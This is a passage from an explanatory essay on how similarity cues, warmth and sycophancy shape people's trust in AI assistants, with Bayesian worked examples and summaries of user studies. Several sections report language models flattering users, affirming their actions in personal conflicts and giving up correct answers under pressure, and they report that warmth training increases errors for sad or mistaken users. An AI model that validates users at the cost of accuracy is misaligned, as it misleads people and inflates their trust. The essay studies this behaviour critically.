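The updating model predicts most of this pattern even if people judge both partners' mistakes alike. One failure lowers trust from 0.80 to 8/11 ≈ 0.73 for a partner that starts at Beta(8, 2), and from 0.60 to 6/11 ≈ 0.55 for one that starts at Beta(6, 4), so the more trusted partner loses more. One success then raises trust to 9/12 = 0.75 and 7/12 ≈ 0.58, which leaves the first partner 0.05 below its starting point and the second only 0.02 below. By the same reasoning, an agent that resembles its user should lose more trust through a visible mistake than one that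 doesn't, even if the user doesn't resent it.

One result doesn't fit. After the apology, people saw the robot's intentions more favourably than before, and the gap between robot and human narrowed on this measure, but the gap in how willing people were to rely on them widened again. All of Guo's measures were questionnaires, so the reliance gap reflects what people said they would do.

### Is the extra trust warranted?

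Trust is calibrated when it matches the agent's reliability. The two travellers' assistant is right 70% of the time, so her initial trust is 10 points too high and his is 10 points too low. The effect on their decisions depends on how accurate they are without help. If she is right 75% of the time alone, following the assistant makes her decisions worse. If he is right 65% of the time alone, ignoring it makes him 5 points less accurate than following it would.

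A shared accent or team colour is almost no evidence that an agent's train times are correct. It could be useful evidence if only the makers of good assistants could afford it, as with an expensive guarantee, but an accent costs the makers of bad assistants no more. Shared taste can be more informative. People can also overtrust agents unlike themselves. In a study by He and colleagues, participants also followed wrong fact-checks from chatbots on the other political side.

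### Sycophancy as similarity on demand

Byrne made a stranger seem to agree with a student by faking the stranger's survey answers. A language model can produce the same agreement during a conversation, once the user has stated an opinion. Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users at the expense of accuracy or useful criticism "sycophancy". A sycophantic model that matches one user's opinion would also have matched the opposite opinion if another user had stated it.

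Sycophancy also interferes with learning from experience. For the traveller who was 80% sure that a hotel was near the station, an honest assistant's agreement raised the chance that it was a good one from 50% to 57%. A good assistant agrees 74% of the time in that example, so if a poor one agrees with everything, agreement should instead lower the chance to

0.74 / (0.74 + 1) ≈ 43%

After five such questions and five agreements, a traveller who assumes honest answers will be 80% sure that the assistant is good, while one who knows how poor assistants behave will be 18% sure. Using the assistant more makes the first traveller's trust less accurate, because she counts agreements as successes.

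Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They then ran two preregistered experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a GPT-4o model over eight exchanges. Hidden instructions made the model treat the person's actions as either reasonable and justified or unreasonable and unjustified.

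People who used the affirming model rated their trust in its ability 8% higher and in its morality 9% higher, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. They were also more convinced that they had been in the right and less willing to apologise or make amends. They used terms such as "objective" and "fair" for the affirming model about as often as the others did for the critical one, so they don't seem to have noticed the flattery.

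These figures compare agreement with condemnation, so, as in Byrne's experiments, they can't show whether agreement attracted people or disagreement put them off. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people each discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, one of which had neither kind of instruction. Separately, they tested how often each version still answered factual questions correctly after a simulated user had repeatedly argued for a wrong answer.

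| Version | Right answers after pressure | Stated trust (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed to put accuracy first | 81.9% | 3.73 |
| Default | 59.6% | 4.26 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | no significant difference from default |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | no significant difference from default |

People trusted the most accurate version less than the default one, but additional sycophancy did not increase trust. This fits Rosenbaum's view that only disagreement has an effect. A simpler explanation is also possible. The default version already agreed with users' stated opinions on 72% to 80% of benchmark questions, which left little room for more agreement.

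The participants never saw the accuracy scores, so Naveed and Fain's result doesn't show that people knowingly prefer wrong answers. It also doesn't show that they dislike accuracy, because participants rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful (3.66, against 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic one), and its instructions may have changed its tone as well as how often it agreed.

### When flattery fails

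Sycophancy doesn't always raise trust. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), 100 people did a task with a language model, and some of them used a version that agreed with their factual mistakes. Those people relied on it only 58% of the time and trusted it less by the end, while the others' trust rose. One way to reconcile this with Cheng and colleagues' results is that people can often find out that a fact is wrong and adjust their trust, but can't easily check a verdict on a quarrel.

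Agreement also seems to raise trust more when it comes without compliments. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Yuan Sun (2025) independently varied whether a model was complimentary or neutral and whether it adapted its position to the user's. Among 224 participants, adapting raised trust in the neutral model but lowered trust in the complimentary one, which also seemed less authentic. Cheng and colleagues found something similar in their other experiment, in which people read a model's verdict on an imagined conflict. Their estimates suggest that affirmation raised trust in the model's morality by about 0.6 points on a scale from 0 to 7 when the model wrote in a machinelike style, and hardly at all when it wrote like a close friend. Compliments may make users suspect that the agreement is insincere. If so, agreement in a neutral tone poses a greater risk to calibrated trust, because users have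 less reason to doubt it.

It is unclear whether the appeal of agreement wears off, but it seems to last at least three weeks. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five preregistered studies with 3,075 people, one of which lasted three weeks. By the end of that study, users were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from a sycophantic AI as from close friends and family. When people could choose between response styles, most chose the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because they thought its advice was better. They might therefore still prefer it after discovering that its advice was poor.

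### Warmer models that make more errors

A friendly manner can affect how much people trust an agent. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, found that it can also make the agent less reliable. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 replies from real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style, telling it to keep the content the same. They then trained five language models on the rewritten replies and tested each model before and after training with questions about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

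The warm models were wrong more often, by 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap grew to 11 points when the question included a false belief, such as a user's guess that the capital of France is London, and to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above the 7.4-point average. Four of the five models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the increase in errors.

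Training itself can damage a model, so Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher also trained three of the models on the same replies rewritten in a cold, concise style. These models did about as well as the originals or better. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it, caused smaller and less consistent drops in performance.

The result on false beliefs may partly reflect how the researchers defined warmth. Their warm style included "validating language" as well as empathy and informal language, and a model that learns to validate people may also learn to validate their mistakes. This can't easily explain the additional errors on questions that contained no opinion. The researchers suggest that people who write warmly also tend to soften unwelcome truths, and that models learn the two habits together. If so, training on examples of warm but honest disagreement might prevent these errors, though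 the researchers leave that question open.

Warmth training is worse for calibration than an accent unrelated to reliability. Warmth raised stated trust in Kadambi and colleagues' chatbots, so if a developer produced that warmth by training, trust could rise while accuracy fell. The extra errors would also be most common in replies to sad or mistaken users, who may be less likely to catch them.

### When a similarity cue could help

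However, trust can also be too low. Jiang and colleagues' selectors lost points because they expected too little of the bots. People who distrust a reliable system may never use it enough to learn that it is reliable, and a similarity cue could get them to try it.

Suppose that a travel assistant is right 90% of the time, and that a traveller is right 75% of the time alone. If his first impression of the assistant is Beta(6, 4), he expects it to be right 60% of the time and doesn't use it. If a familiar accent shifts that impression to Beta(8, 2), he expects 80% and tries it. After 9 successes in 10 tasks, he expects 17/20 = 0.85, and his trust no longer depends much on the accent. The accent makes his trust more accurate both at the start and later.

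This works only because the assistant is right more often than the traveller. If it were right 60% of the time, the same accent would lead him to take bad advice until he had noticed enough mistakes, so somebody has to measure the system's reliability before adding the cue. He also has to learn how the advice turned out, and the early mistakes must do little harm, which is much more true of restaurants than of medicines. The cue must not change the answers either. An accent can meet that condition, but agreeing with the user's opinions can't if they are about the question at hand, and warmth training evidently doesn't always.

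Even then, the cue has to affect reliance, and experiments such as Basoah and colleagues' give little reason to expect that it will. Removing whatever puts people off a reliable system may be more promising. Naveed and Fain's accuracy-first model might have earned more trust if it had disagreed more politely, but they didn't vary politeness separately.

A developer who knows that users trust a system too little must also know roughly how reliable it is, and could show them that reliability figure. This would raise trust in a reliable system and lower it in an unreliable one, which a similarity cue such as a shared accent can't do. The cue would be worth adding only if people ignored the figure. An experiment could test this by giving some users the figure, some the accent and some both.
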